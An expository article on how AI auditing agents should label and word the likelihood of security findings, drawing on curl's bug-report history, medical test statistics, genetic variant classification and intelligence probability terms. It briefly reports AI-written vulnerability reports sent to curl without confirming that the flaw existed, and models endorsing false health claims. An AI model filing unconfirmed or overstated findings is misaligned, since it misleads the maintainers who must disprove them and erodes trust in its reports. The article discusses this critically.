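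Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real defect, almost the same rate as in Anthropic's May sample. But only 11% described what curl accepts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says the project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity issues. A hit rate should therefore be reported with the severity range it covers, who judged the findings, and the definition they used. A team that wants a rate for its unassessed findings can assess a random sample of 200, which would estimate a rate near 60% to within about seven percentage points.

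### Fact-checking labels and the meaning of "unknown"

Fact-checkers usually use three labels: supported, refuted and not enough evidence. The third can mean that the sources don't address the claim, that the checker couldn't open them or that they contradict one another.

Models also use the verdict "not enough information" inconsistently. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims, each paired with the scientific study it misrepresented. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". With a short prompt and the full study, GPT-5 chose "not enough information" 46.8% of the time. With a detailed prompt and the same studies, it did so 9.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 74.6%. Much of the 46.8% therefore reflected the instructions, not the evidence.

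Under the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained less but endorsed slightly more of the false claims, 39% instead of 32%. It gave every claim the same verdict on all three runs, including the false claims it endorsed, so agreement between runs of one model is not the kind of repeatability that a verdict needs.

GPT-5 labelled 84.9% of the claims incorrect when it was given no study, a higher share than when it was given the evidence. It may have memorized published fact-checks, or it may lean towards "incorrect", which was always the right answer because every claim in the set was false. Either way, it had not checked any evidence that would justify the label "refuted". An agent should have to cite the passage that refutes a claim before it can label the claim "refuted".

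The passage doesn't have to be the one an expert would choose. Under the detailed prompt, GPT-5's reasoning matched the human fact-checker's for only 32% of the claims. But when Ghafoor and colleagues split its explanations into separate lines of argument, about 82% of those arguments either matched the expert's or held up when checked against the study.

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested an "unknown" label on medical exam questions. GPT-5.5 marked each answer option true, false or unknown. When it relied on memory, it was wrong on about 10% of the options and chose "unknown" on only 2%. When the researchers supplied a line of reasoning drawn from a medical database, it was wrong on 4% and chose "unknown" on 3%. Though rare, the label was meaningful, because the models were less confident where they used it.

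The researchers then used "unknown" as a signal to fetch more evidence. They had the model write out its reasoning, judge each option, and look up medical definitions for the options it had marked unknown. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. In a smaller trial, asking again without the definitions changed one answer in 400. The lookup probably explains less of the gain than these results suggest, because only 64 of the roughly 170 additional correct answers came from options marked unknown, and the second prompt also told the model that exactly one option was right. An auditing agent that reports "could not check" should name the missing evidence and search for it, because asking the same question again is unlikely to help.

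### Scores built from the verifier's analysis

A verifier's written analysis contains clues to whether its verdict is sound. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) has a model split a text into claims, check each against a source document and then give an overall verdict. A program measures how many steps of the analysis agree with the verdict, how evenly the claims divide, and how many of the quotations appear in the source. A formula fitted to past cases then computes a confidence score from these measurements and cruder ones, such as length and the number of hedging words.

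On public tests, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.91, depending on the model and the material. On three of the company's own checks, having a person review the 18 to 23% of verdicts with the lowest scores would have caught 71 to 88% of the errors. But much of the score's performance came from the crude features. On FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia passages, the crude features alone reached an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for all the features together.

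The method can't detect a mistake that the verifier makes consistently. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, the analysis was largely consistent with the wrong conclusion. So although a well-argued report may deserve more trust than a muddled one, it doesn't justify the same verdict as a test.

The sample prompt in *VERDI* also shows how a verdict list can go wrong. It tells the model to mark a claim "fabricated" if the source has no supporting evidence and "not found" if the claim can't be checked. In the paper's example, the claim that an applicant led a team is marked "fabricated" because the résumé doesn't mention it. That label is reasonable for judging whether the writer had a source, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the applicant never led a team. The prompt also defines overall verdicts for texts in which every claim is verified and texts with at least one fabricated claim,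 but not for a text with one "not found" claim and no fabricated ones.

### What it costs to demand proof, or not to

The main drawback of demanding proof is that it discards true findings that are hard to demonstrate. In the earlier example of 200 candidates, a team that kept only the confirmed findings would throw away 13 of the 40 real flaws. The losses would be concentrated among flaws that appear only on an unusual operating system or with the settings of a live server, because these are harder to demonstrate. A team could therefore have excellent hit rates but get no warnings about some of its systems.

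Cloudflare reduces this loss with a "wishlist", where agents record tools and environments they lack. Agents have written to it 25,472 times. In one entry, an agent asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system so that it could confirm a test from start to finish. When a person supplies the missing item, the system can rerun that exact task, which it could not do if it had deleted the finding as false.

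The curl project has had the opposite problem. More than 15% of the vulnerability reports it received used to be real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted plausible AI-written reports without confirming that the problem existed. Volunteers had to disprove them one by one. The project ended its reward programme on February 1, 2026.

By April, the quality had recovered. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the confirmed share at 15 to 16%, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The end of the rewards and better AI tools may both have contributed. The workload still grew. In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports were vulnerabilities. In the time it took those 100 to arrive, curl now gets about 200, of which roughly 31 are vulnerabilities. The number that are not has risen from at least 95 to roughly 169, although many of these describe ordinary bugs worth fixing.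 In October, with its main maintainers overloaded, the project moved low- and medium-severity reports to its public issue tracker so that more people could help.

curl's guide for people who report flaws asks for a reproducer, because the maintainers need one anyway and otherwise have to write it themselves. This is a sensible rule for reports to strangers, since an agent can usually write the test for less than it costs a volunteer to do so. A company's own security team can afford to be more lenient and test its "traced, not reproduced" findings itself, as long as their hit rate is above its action threshold.

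A test that reproduces a behaviour proves only that the behaviour occurs. curl's maintainers complain about AI-written reports in which an improbable sequence of options causes unexpected behaviour that no real application would trigger. A verdict list for security findings should therefore include "the test reproduces the behaviour", and a separate field should record whether an attacker gains anything from it.

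## What medical test reports show about categories and probabilities

A maintainer who reads "traced, not reproduced" knows what evidence exists, but not how much that evidence raises the probability that the flaw is real. Medical laboratories have the same problem when they report a test result to a doctor whose patient they have never seen.

### From a test result to a probability

Two rates describe a medical test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose both are 90%. Then 90% of people with the disease test positive, compared with 10% of people without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

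$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

For a negative result the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

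$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{LR}$$

If 1% of the people tested have the disease, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result that multiplies the odds by 9 raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If half have it, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same result raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

| Base rate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
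|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

A laboratory that doesn't know the base rate for a patient therefore can't give the probability of disease, but it can still report the strength of the evidence. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* (2021) gives similar advice to pathologists who testify in court. The odds before the expert's evidence depend on the rest of the case, which the expert isn't competent to judge, so the expert should report only the likelihood ratio.

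### Taking a hit rate to another codebase

The same arithmetic shows why a verdict's hit rate can mislead when a team applies it to new code. In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 candidate flaws were real. The agent marked 27 of those 40 "confirmed", along with 3 of the 160 false candidates, so the likelihood ratio of "confirmed" is 67.5% divided by 1.9%, or 36. The last column below shows the effect of moving the agent to a codebase where only 5% of candidates are real.

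| Verdict | Share of real flaws | Share of false candidates | Likelihood ratio | Hit rate at 20% base rate | Hit rate at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 67.5% | 1.9% | 36 | 90% | 65% |
| Indicated | 27.5% | 36.9% | 0.75 | 16% | 4% |
| Not reproduced | 5% | 61.3% | 0.08 | 2% | 0.4% |

The share of "confirmed" findings that are real falls from 90% to 65%, even though the agent is no worse at telling real candidates from false ones. This assumes the agent still confirms the same shares of real and false candidates, which may not hold if the new code is harder to test.

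The "indicated" verdict has a likelihood ratio below 1, so an "indicated" finding is slightly less likely to be real than a candidate nobody has examined, even though the word sounds like support. This is because the agent would have confirmed most of the real findings.

### Breast imaging: a range and an action in one label

BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for reporting breast images, gives most of its categories both a range of probabilities and a recommended action. The current edition, v2025, keeps the 2013 ranges, according to a review by Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*

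| Category | Meaning | Probability of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier images |
| 1 and 2 | Negative, or a benign finding | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another look in six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
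| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Known | Treatment |

Categories 1 to 5 are binned probabilities, while 0 and 6 are evidence categories. Category 0 works like "could not check", so that readers don't mistake an unfinished examination for a reassuring one. Category 3 also has an evidence requirement. A radiologist may use it only after a full diagnostic examination, not after a screening mammogram alone.

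The 2% boundary is an action threshold, because doctors usually recommend a biopsy above it. The boundaries at 10% and 50% don't change that recommendation, but they can matter after the biopsy. Suppose a biopsy misses 2% of cancers and gives no false positives. A benign result then leaves a 0.1% chance of cancer in a patient who started at 5%, and a 7% chance in one who started at 80%. The second patient may well need another biopsy, but a doctor who had seen only "category 4" would not know that.

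Radiologists can attach probabilities to what they see because researchers have counted how often each appearance turns out to be cancer. Calcium deposits in fine lines or branches are malignant in roughly 50 to 70% of cases and belong in category 4C. Three other suspicious patterns are malignant in roughly 7 to 29% of cases and belong in category 4B.

In one large series that Kaplan and Aydemir cite, about 34% of category 4 findings and 81% of category 5 findings were cancer. They take this as support for the official ranges, but 81% is well below the 95% minimum for category 5. The category 4 figure barely tests its range, which runs from 2 to 95%. A clinic would do better to report its own observed rate next to the official range.

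The 2025 edition makes two changes that a designer of agent reports could copy. Basic audits used to concentrate on categories 4, 5 and 6. They now also cover the outcomes of category 3 patients, so a clinic can see how many cancers it called "probably benign". The edition also lets radiologists separate the category from the recommended action, because two patients with the same probability of cancer may need different care.

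### Genetic variants: rules of evidence that nearly fit Bayes' rule

When a genetic laboratory finds a variant, a difference in a patient's DNA, it uses evidence on whether the variant causes disease to assign it to a category. Most laboratories follow guidelines that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published in 2015 with another professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The laboratory rates each item of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. For example, the variant's absence from healthy populations is moderate evidence, and a laboratory experiment that shows damage is strong evidence. The laboratory then applies rules for combining the items to place the variant in one of five categories: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign.

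The committee that wrote these rules did not consider Bayes' rule. In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (2018), Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether the rules fit it anyway. They noticed that the guidelines often let two items of one strength replace one item of the next strength up. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent items multiply, so this exchange works only if each level's ratio is the square of the one below. They chose a ratio of 350 for very strong evidence, which makes the ratio 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting.

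Take a variant with one strong and one moderate item, and a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 18.7 \times 4.33 \approx 9$$

Odds of 9 to 1 are 90%, exactly where "likely pathogenic" begins, and the 2015 rules give this combination the same verdict.

For 16 of the 18 combinations of evidence in the guidelines, the category matches the calculated probability. The guidelines classify a variant with two strong items of evidence as "pathogenic", but its probability is only 97.5%, below the 99% that the researchers required for that category. A variant with one very strong and one moderate item is classified as only "likely pathogenic", although its probability is 99.4%. No choice of base rate and likelihood ratios made all 18 combinations consistent.

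This result is striking for rules that a committee wrote by judgment, but it shows only that the rules are consistent with one another. It doesn't show whether 90% of "likely pathogenic" variants cause disease. Tavtigian and colleagues chose a ratio of 350 because it reproduced the categories, not because anyone had measured it by counting variants. They recommend testing the weights against experimental data.

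The formula also handles conflicting evidence better than the original rules, which call a variant uncertain if the evidence is "contradictory" but don't define how contradictory it must be. Two strong items for and one strong item against give a probability of 67.5%, which is uncertain. But one very strong and two moderate items for, with one item of the weakest grade ("supporting") against, give 99.7%. An auditing agent's "evidence conflicts" verdict has the same weakness if a stray comment in the code is enough to trigger it despite a working exploit.

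### From likelihood ratios to points

Multiplying ratios by hand is awkward, so geneticists now often add points instead. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* (2024) describes how to convert a likelihood ratio to points by taking its logarithm to base 2.08. A supporting item is worth 1 point, a moderate item 2, a strong item 4 and a very strong item 8, while evidence against pathogenicity scores negative points. According to *Lynch Syndrome* (2026), a review of one hereditary cancer condition, a total of 0 to 5 means "uncertain", 6 to 9 "likely pathogenic" and 10 or more "pathogenic".

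A positive result on the medical test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be worth 3 points. The table shows what several point totals imply at three base rates.

| Points | Likelihood ratio | Verdict | 1% base rate | 10% base rate | 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Uncertain | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 9 | Uncertain | 8% | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 81 | Likely pathogenic | 45% | 90% | 97% |
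| 10 | 1,514 | Pathogenic | 94% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The verdicts match their intended probabilities when the base rate is 10% and remain tolerable up to about 32%. At a base rate of 1%, a "likely pathogenic" variant is more likely harmless than not. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, 2020) names as a weakness that the points are tied to a narrow range of base rates and that users can't see that Bayes' rule is involved.

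ACMG (2025) announced that a revision called SVC v4.0 will keep the five verdicts and make a points system part of the official standard. The revision was still in trials in mid-2026, and a third pilot launched on July 14 (*All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*). ClinGen, the consortium that publishes this log and develops rules for classifying variants, warns laboratories not to use the draft for patients.

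### What ends up under "uncertain"

"Uncertain significance" covers variants with a 10 to 90% chance of causing disease. It includes both a variant that nobody has studied and one with 5 points, whose chance is 81% at the usual base rate. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about a third of reports on panels of many genes include at least one uncertain variant.

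Of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify, 75 to 95% move towards benign. Those not reclassified may differ, but a patient who takes "uncertain" to mean fifty-fifty will probably worry too much. Mighton and colleagues describe clinicians making mistakes in both directions. Some treat an uncertain variant as the cause of the illness, which can lead to the wrong care, and others dismiss it as irrelevant.

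The advice to laboratories on reporting uncertain variants depends on the base rate. Laboratories should report uncertain variants that are relevant to a patient's symptoms, because such patients are more likely to have a harmful variant and further tests may show whether the uncertain variant is harmful. In most screening of healthy people, laboratories should not report uncertain variants. An auditing agent could likewise report a weak lead when a team is investigating a break-in and omit it from a routine scan.

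Some laboratories already divide the class into high, mid and low. One laboratory drops the low group from its hereditary cancer reports, and another reported only the high group in a population screening study. ClinVar, a public database of variants, accepts all three labels, and the new standard will define them by points.

Finer labels are harder to apply consistently. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues (2026) had specialists at clinical laboratories classify 30 genetic variants, each of which was classified 26 times on average. On a three-level scale that merged "pathogenic" with "likely pathogenic" and "benign" with "likely benign", agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30 variants. On a seven-level scale that kept those labels separate and split "uncertain" into three levels, agreement exceeded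 90% for only 19. For one DNA deletion, 16 specialists chose "likely pathogenic" and ten chose some level of "uncertain".

The organizers gave everyone the same evidence, so laboratories that gather their own may well disagree more. Different rules can also change a variant's classification. *Improving genetic diagnosis by disease-specific, ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines for hearing loss* applied two sets of rules to the same 169 variants. 13% were classified as pathogenic under the general 2015 rules, compared with 30% under rules written for hearing loss. Nearly half were uncertain under both.

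Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is sensible, either. In the pilot, all 26 classifications of one variant were "likely benign" because of a single point against it, yet 42% of the specialists disagreed with that result. Zero points corresponds to 10%, the edge of the uncertain class, so even the weakest evidence against a variant moves it into "likely benign". Designers of an agent's verdict list should check whether the smallest piece of evidence can change the verdict at each boundary.

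### Counting people instead of multiplying probabilities

Few readers can work out what a test result means from a base rate, a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate. The best-tested remedy is to state all three as natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts from one group. For the test above, with a base rate of 1%:

Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease.

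Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems given as probabilities and 24% solved them given as natural frequencies (counts). The effect can be larger among people with relevant training. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) answered 7% of problems correctly with probabilities and 45% with counts. On the simplest problem, correct answers rose from 1% to 59%. Among managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, correct answers rose from 20% to 39%.

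Even when given counts, about three-quarters of the people in the meta-analysis failed to solve the problems. Weber and colleagues found that many participants had converted the counts back into probabilities and then made mistakes. Training may help. According to the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015), brief instruction with tree diagrams of natural frequencies made intelligence analysts' estimates more coherent.

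People in these experiments had to do the calculation themselves, but readers of an agent's report need not. If the team knows the base rate, a program can apply Bayes' rule and the report can give the answer as a count, such as "27 of the last 30 findings with this verdict were real." If the team doesn't know the base rate, the report could give the result for two plausible base rates, so readers can see how much the result changes.

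### Likelihood ratios in words

Forensic scientists often translate a likelihood ratio into a phrase such as "strong support", but the phrases vary between scales. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) points out that a ratio of 30 to 100 is "very strong evidence" on one scale from statistics, while guidance from the UK's forensic regulator uses "much more probable" for 100 to 1,000.

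The study found that the likelihood ratios it measured for face comparisons were modest compared with what examiners' phrases imply. It suggests that the scales behind those phrases grew out of DNA evidence, where ratios are enormous, and it criticizes organizations for adopting the scales without published validation. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) derived likelihood ratios from studies of examiners' error rates and reached a similar conclusion about firearms. The same criticism would apply to an AI agent that calls its evidence "strong" without having measured a likelihood ratio.

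Readers can also treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In experiments published in 2013, the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues had people read a summary of a theft trial that included an expert's opinion. When the expert's evidence weakly supported guilt, readers tended to become less convinced of the defendant's guilt. The effect was clearest when the expert used words instead of numbers, and it did not appear when the evidence favored the defendant. Readers may have reasoned that a prosecutor with better evidence would have presented it.

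That inference would be correct for the "indicated" verdict in the example above, but wrong for a weak clue that the agent came across and did not follow up. A report can prevent the confusion by stating both which way the evidence points and how much the agent has investigated, as in "This makes the flaw slightly more likely; the agent has not tried to reproduce it."

### Where agents differ from medical tests

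The makers of a medical test run it on people known to have the disease and people known not to, then publish its error rate for each group. Agents often lack such figures. To measure an agent's sensitivity in full, a team would need a list of every real flaw in some codebase, which Cloudflare doesn't have. Specificity is even harder to define for a whole codebase, because nobody can say how many places count as "not a flaw". A team can avoid both problems by measuring the rates within a fixed list of candidates, as in the example of 200 candidates, but the resulting ratio doesn't account for flaws that never made the list.

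A laboratory also runs a test once, by a fixed procedure, whereas an agent can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to exploit a nonexistent flaw has a 2% chance of appearing to work, perhaps because of a faulty test set-up. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one misleading success is 33%. This lowers the maximum likelihood ratio of "an exploit worked" from 50 for a single attempt to about 3. The agent should report how many attempts it made, and someone should rerun the successful one in a fresh environment.

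Multiplying likelihood ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Two agents that each provide a likelihood ratio of 9 would together raise a base rate of 10% to 90% if their errors were unrelated. If the second agent runs on the same model and always repeats the first one's verdict, the correct figure is 50%. Tavtigian and colleagues also had to assume independence for genetic evidence, but geneticists can at least draw on separate experiments, family histories and population surveys. An agent's trace, its summary of the documentation and its review of its own work may all rest on the same misread line.

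A team can estimate the ratio for each verdict from the same resolved findings it uses to test the agent's probabilities. Without resolved findings, the agent can describe its evidence, but neither "strong" nor "nine times more likely" is based on measurement.

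## Choosing likelihood words that readers understand alike

In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, assessed the CIA plan that led to the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which about a thousand Cuban exiles would land and try to overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success." The Chiefs had privately put that chance at about 30%, according to Friedman and colleagues, who draw on a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, thought people would take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good." President Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds and authorized the invasion, which failed within days.

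The memorandum had another problem besides the word "fair." It gave a "favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success, then added that ultimate success would depend on political factors such as a sizeable popular uprising. A hurried reader could easily apply the favorable assessment to the whole plan. Writing "30%" would have helped only if the Chiefs had also made clear which event it referred to.

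### Kent's "serious possibility"

US intelligence analysts had run into the same difficulty ten years earlier. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

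Kent and a colleague first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence and that readers wouldn't notice them. They then started from the numbers and settled on five terms, each with a central value and a margin that give these approximate ranges:

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
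| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

The scale has small gaps. For example, it has no term for 15%.

Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Analysts were never to modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". He also objected to using two hedges for one judgment, as in "we believe it is likely". If each hedge meant 75%, together they would mean about 56%, which no writer intends. Agents often write this way ("this appears likely to be exploitable"), and the reader can't tell whether the second hedge lowers the probability.

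Kent's colleagues never agreed on a fixed vocabulary. Some, whom he called the "poets", thought that language could convey only a general sense of the odds. He conceded their point that even a careful writer may have careless readers.

### The official lists

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now requires analysts to use a fixed list of likelihood words. The list appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*.

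| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0, up to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
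| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The two lists differ near the middle. A finding at 42% is "unlikely" on the US list and a "realistic possibility" on the UK list, a phrase that breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible". The US ranges share their endpoints, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The UK ranges have gaps between them, and exactly 50% has no term. A program that assigns the terms needs a rule for these cases, especially since models tend to give round numbers.

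Neither list suits rare events. "Remote chance" covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in 10,000, which call for very different precautions if the event would be a disaster.

Even a correctly chosen word can suggest the wrong action. The maintainer whose action threshold is 10% should investigate a finding at 30%, but 30% is "unlikely" on both lists, which sounds like a reason to ignore the finding. Kent wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the writer meant. He suggested using a few more words. A number would also work.

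### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. The UK government also rates how sound a judgment's basis is separately from how likely the judgment is to be true.

The rule came from readers' complaints. Senior officials were frustrated by confusing confidence statements, according to a National Intelligence University paper (2024) released about five years after it was written. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the President's Daily Brief to put confidence and likelihood in separate statements, and the 2015 directive extended the rule.

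Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences did not end the confusion. The paper reports that agencies still disagreed about what justifies each confidence level and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". It adds that likelihood and confidence are not independent. An analyst could plausibly hold with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but the paper calls it nonsensical to say "almost certainly" with low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty.

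That is right for an invasion, but there are exceptions when the base rate is extreme. An agent that has barely looked at a file can still be almost certain that it contains no deliberate backdoor, because very few files have one. The agent should say that its judgment rests on the base rate rather than on a review of the code.

The US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, published in January 2017, shows how a report can blur likelihood and confidence. It included a guide to likelihood terms, but as Friedman and colleagues point out, its key judgments used none of them. On the judgment that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" and the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers can't tell from this wording whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely to be true, or thought it was equally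 likely but was less satisfied with the sources.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that confidence levels often work as a three-step probability scale. They also consider a more charitable reading, in which "we assess" expressed how likely a claim was and "high confidence" expressed how strong its basis was. On that reading, the agencies separated the two but left the likelihood vague.

### What readers think the words mean

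An official list works only if readers know it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the US list to 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appeared in two statements. For each statement, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the intended probability.

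The researchers randomly assigned people to see a likelihood word alone, with a link to the full table, with a range that appeared on mouseover, or with its range in brackets. They measured the overlap between the range each person thought the word meant and the official range, as a share of the total span the two covered. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so someone who took it to mean 1–15% would share 10 percentage points out of a span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

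| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table helped little, partly because only 47% of the people who had the link opened it, and they checked it for an average of two statements out of eight. But even among people who opened it, the overlap was only 44%.

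Readers who saw the brackets could have copied their answers from the printed range, so the result for brackets is less impressive than it looks. More surprisingly, 18% of their best estimates still fell outside that range. The experiment shows that brackets convey the writer's meaning better, but it did not test whether they lead to better decisions. That depends on how readers act on numbers and words.

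Readers disagreed more about negative terms than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". With an average estimate of 29% for "unlikely" and a spread that wide, some readers who share a 25% threshold for acting would act on the word and others would not. Where both wordings are natural, an agent could write "the framework is likely to block this attack" instead of "this attack is unlikely to work".

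Wintle and colleagues summarize earlier experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues that used statements from the UN climate panel's reports. In one, 21% of readers' best estimates matched the official meaning when they saw only the word, 19% when they also had a table and 30% when the text included the range. The panel's open-ended definitions may partly explain the lower figures. "Likely" means above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%, so readers may not know whether "likely" stops at 90%. In another study, readers' estimates were less drawn towards the middle when the text gave both ends of the range.

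Writers who resist printing numbers can get used to them. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added numbers to the likelihood words in its reports, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts objected at first that the figures would look scientifically measured. The unit's head later reported that people had grown used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments.

### How language models use and read the words

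An agent's report may go to another agent, and both may use likelihood words differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values that people give to 115 expressions of certainty, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then had models answer questions using such expressions, and fitted a value to each expression according to how often the answers containing it were correct. Here are some of the results for GPT-4o, an older model, on science questions:

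| Expression | Value given by people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The fitted values describe how well GPT-4o's words predicted its accuracy, not how it would define them. A model could define "very likely" exactly as people do and still be wrong most of the time when it uses the phrase. The individual values also look unreliable. A value of exactly zero for "likely" is hard to believe, and "can" and "reasonable to assume" have the same fitted value as "very likely".

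The broader result is more convincing. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's expressions predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.41 when scored with the human values, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.6 when scored with fitted values. Values fitted to one model also worked moderately well on others. A team that lets an agent choose its own likelihood words should therefore measure how often the claims marked with each word turn out to be right, as it would for any other verdict.

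Interpreting likelihood words is a separate skill from choosing them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models translated likelihood words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' own beliefs about the statement containing the word distorted the translation much more than people's beliefs did. The paper's own study removes the statement and the speaker to examine how models interpret the words themselves.

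This distortion could mislead agents that work in a chain. Suppose the first agent reports that the framework is "unlikely" to clean file names, meaning 25%. A second agent that believes most frameworks clean them might read the word as 40%, and so count its own prior belief as part of the first agent's evidence. Sending the number 0.25 in a separate field would at least remove the need to interpret a word.

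### The Admiralty code

Military intelligence has long used a two-character code that grades a source separately from the information it supplies. The letter rates the source and the number rates the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
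| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Suppose a vendor's usually reliable documentation states that the upload function cleans file names, but the agent's trace contradicts this. The claim's code would be B5. A single grade of "medium" would hide both the source's reliability and the contradiction.

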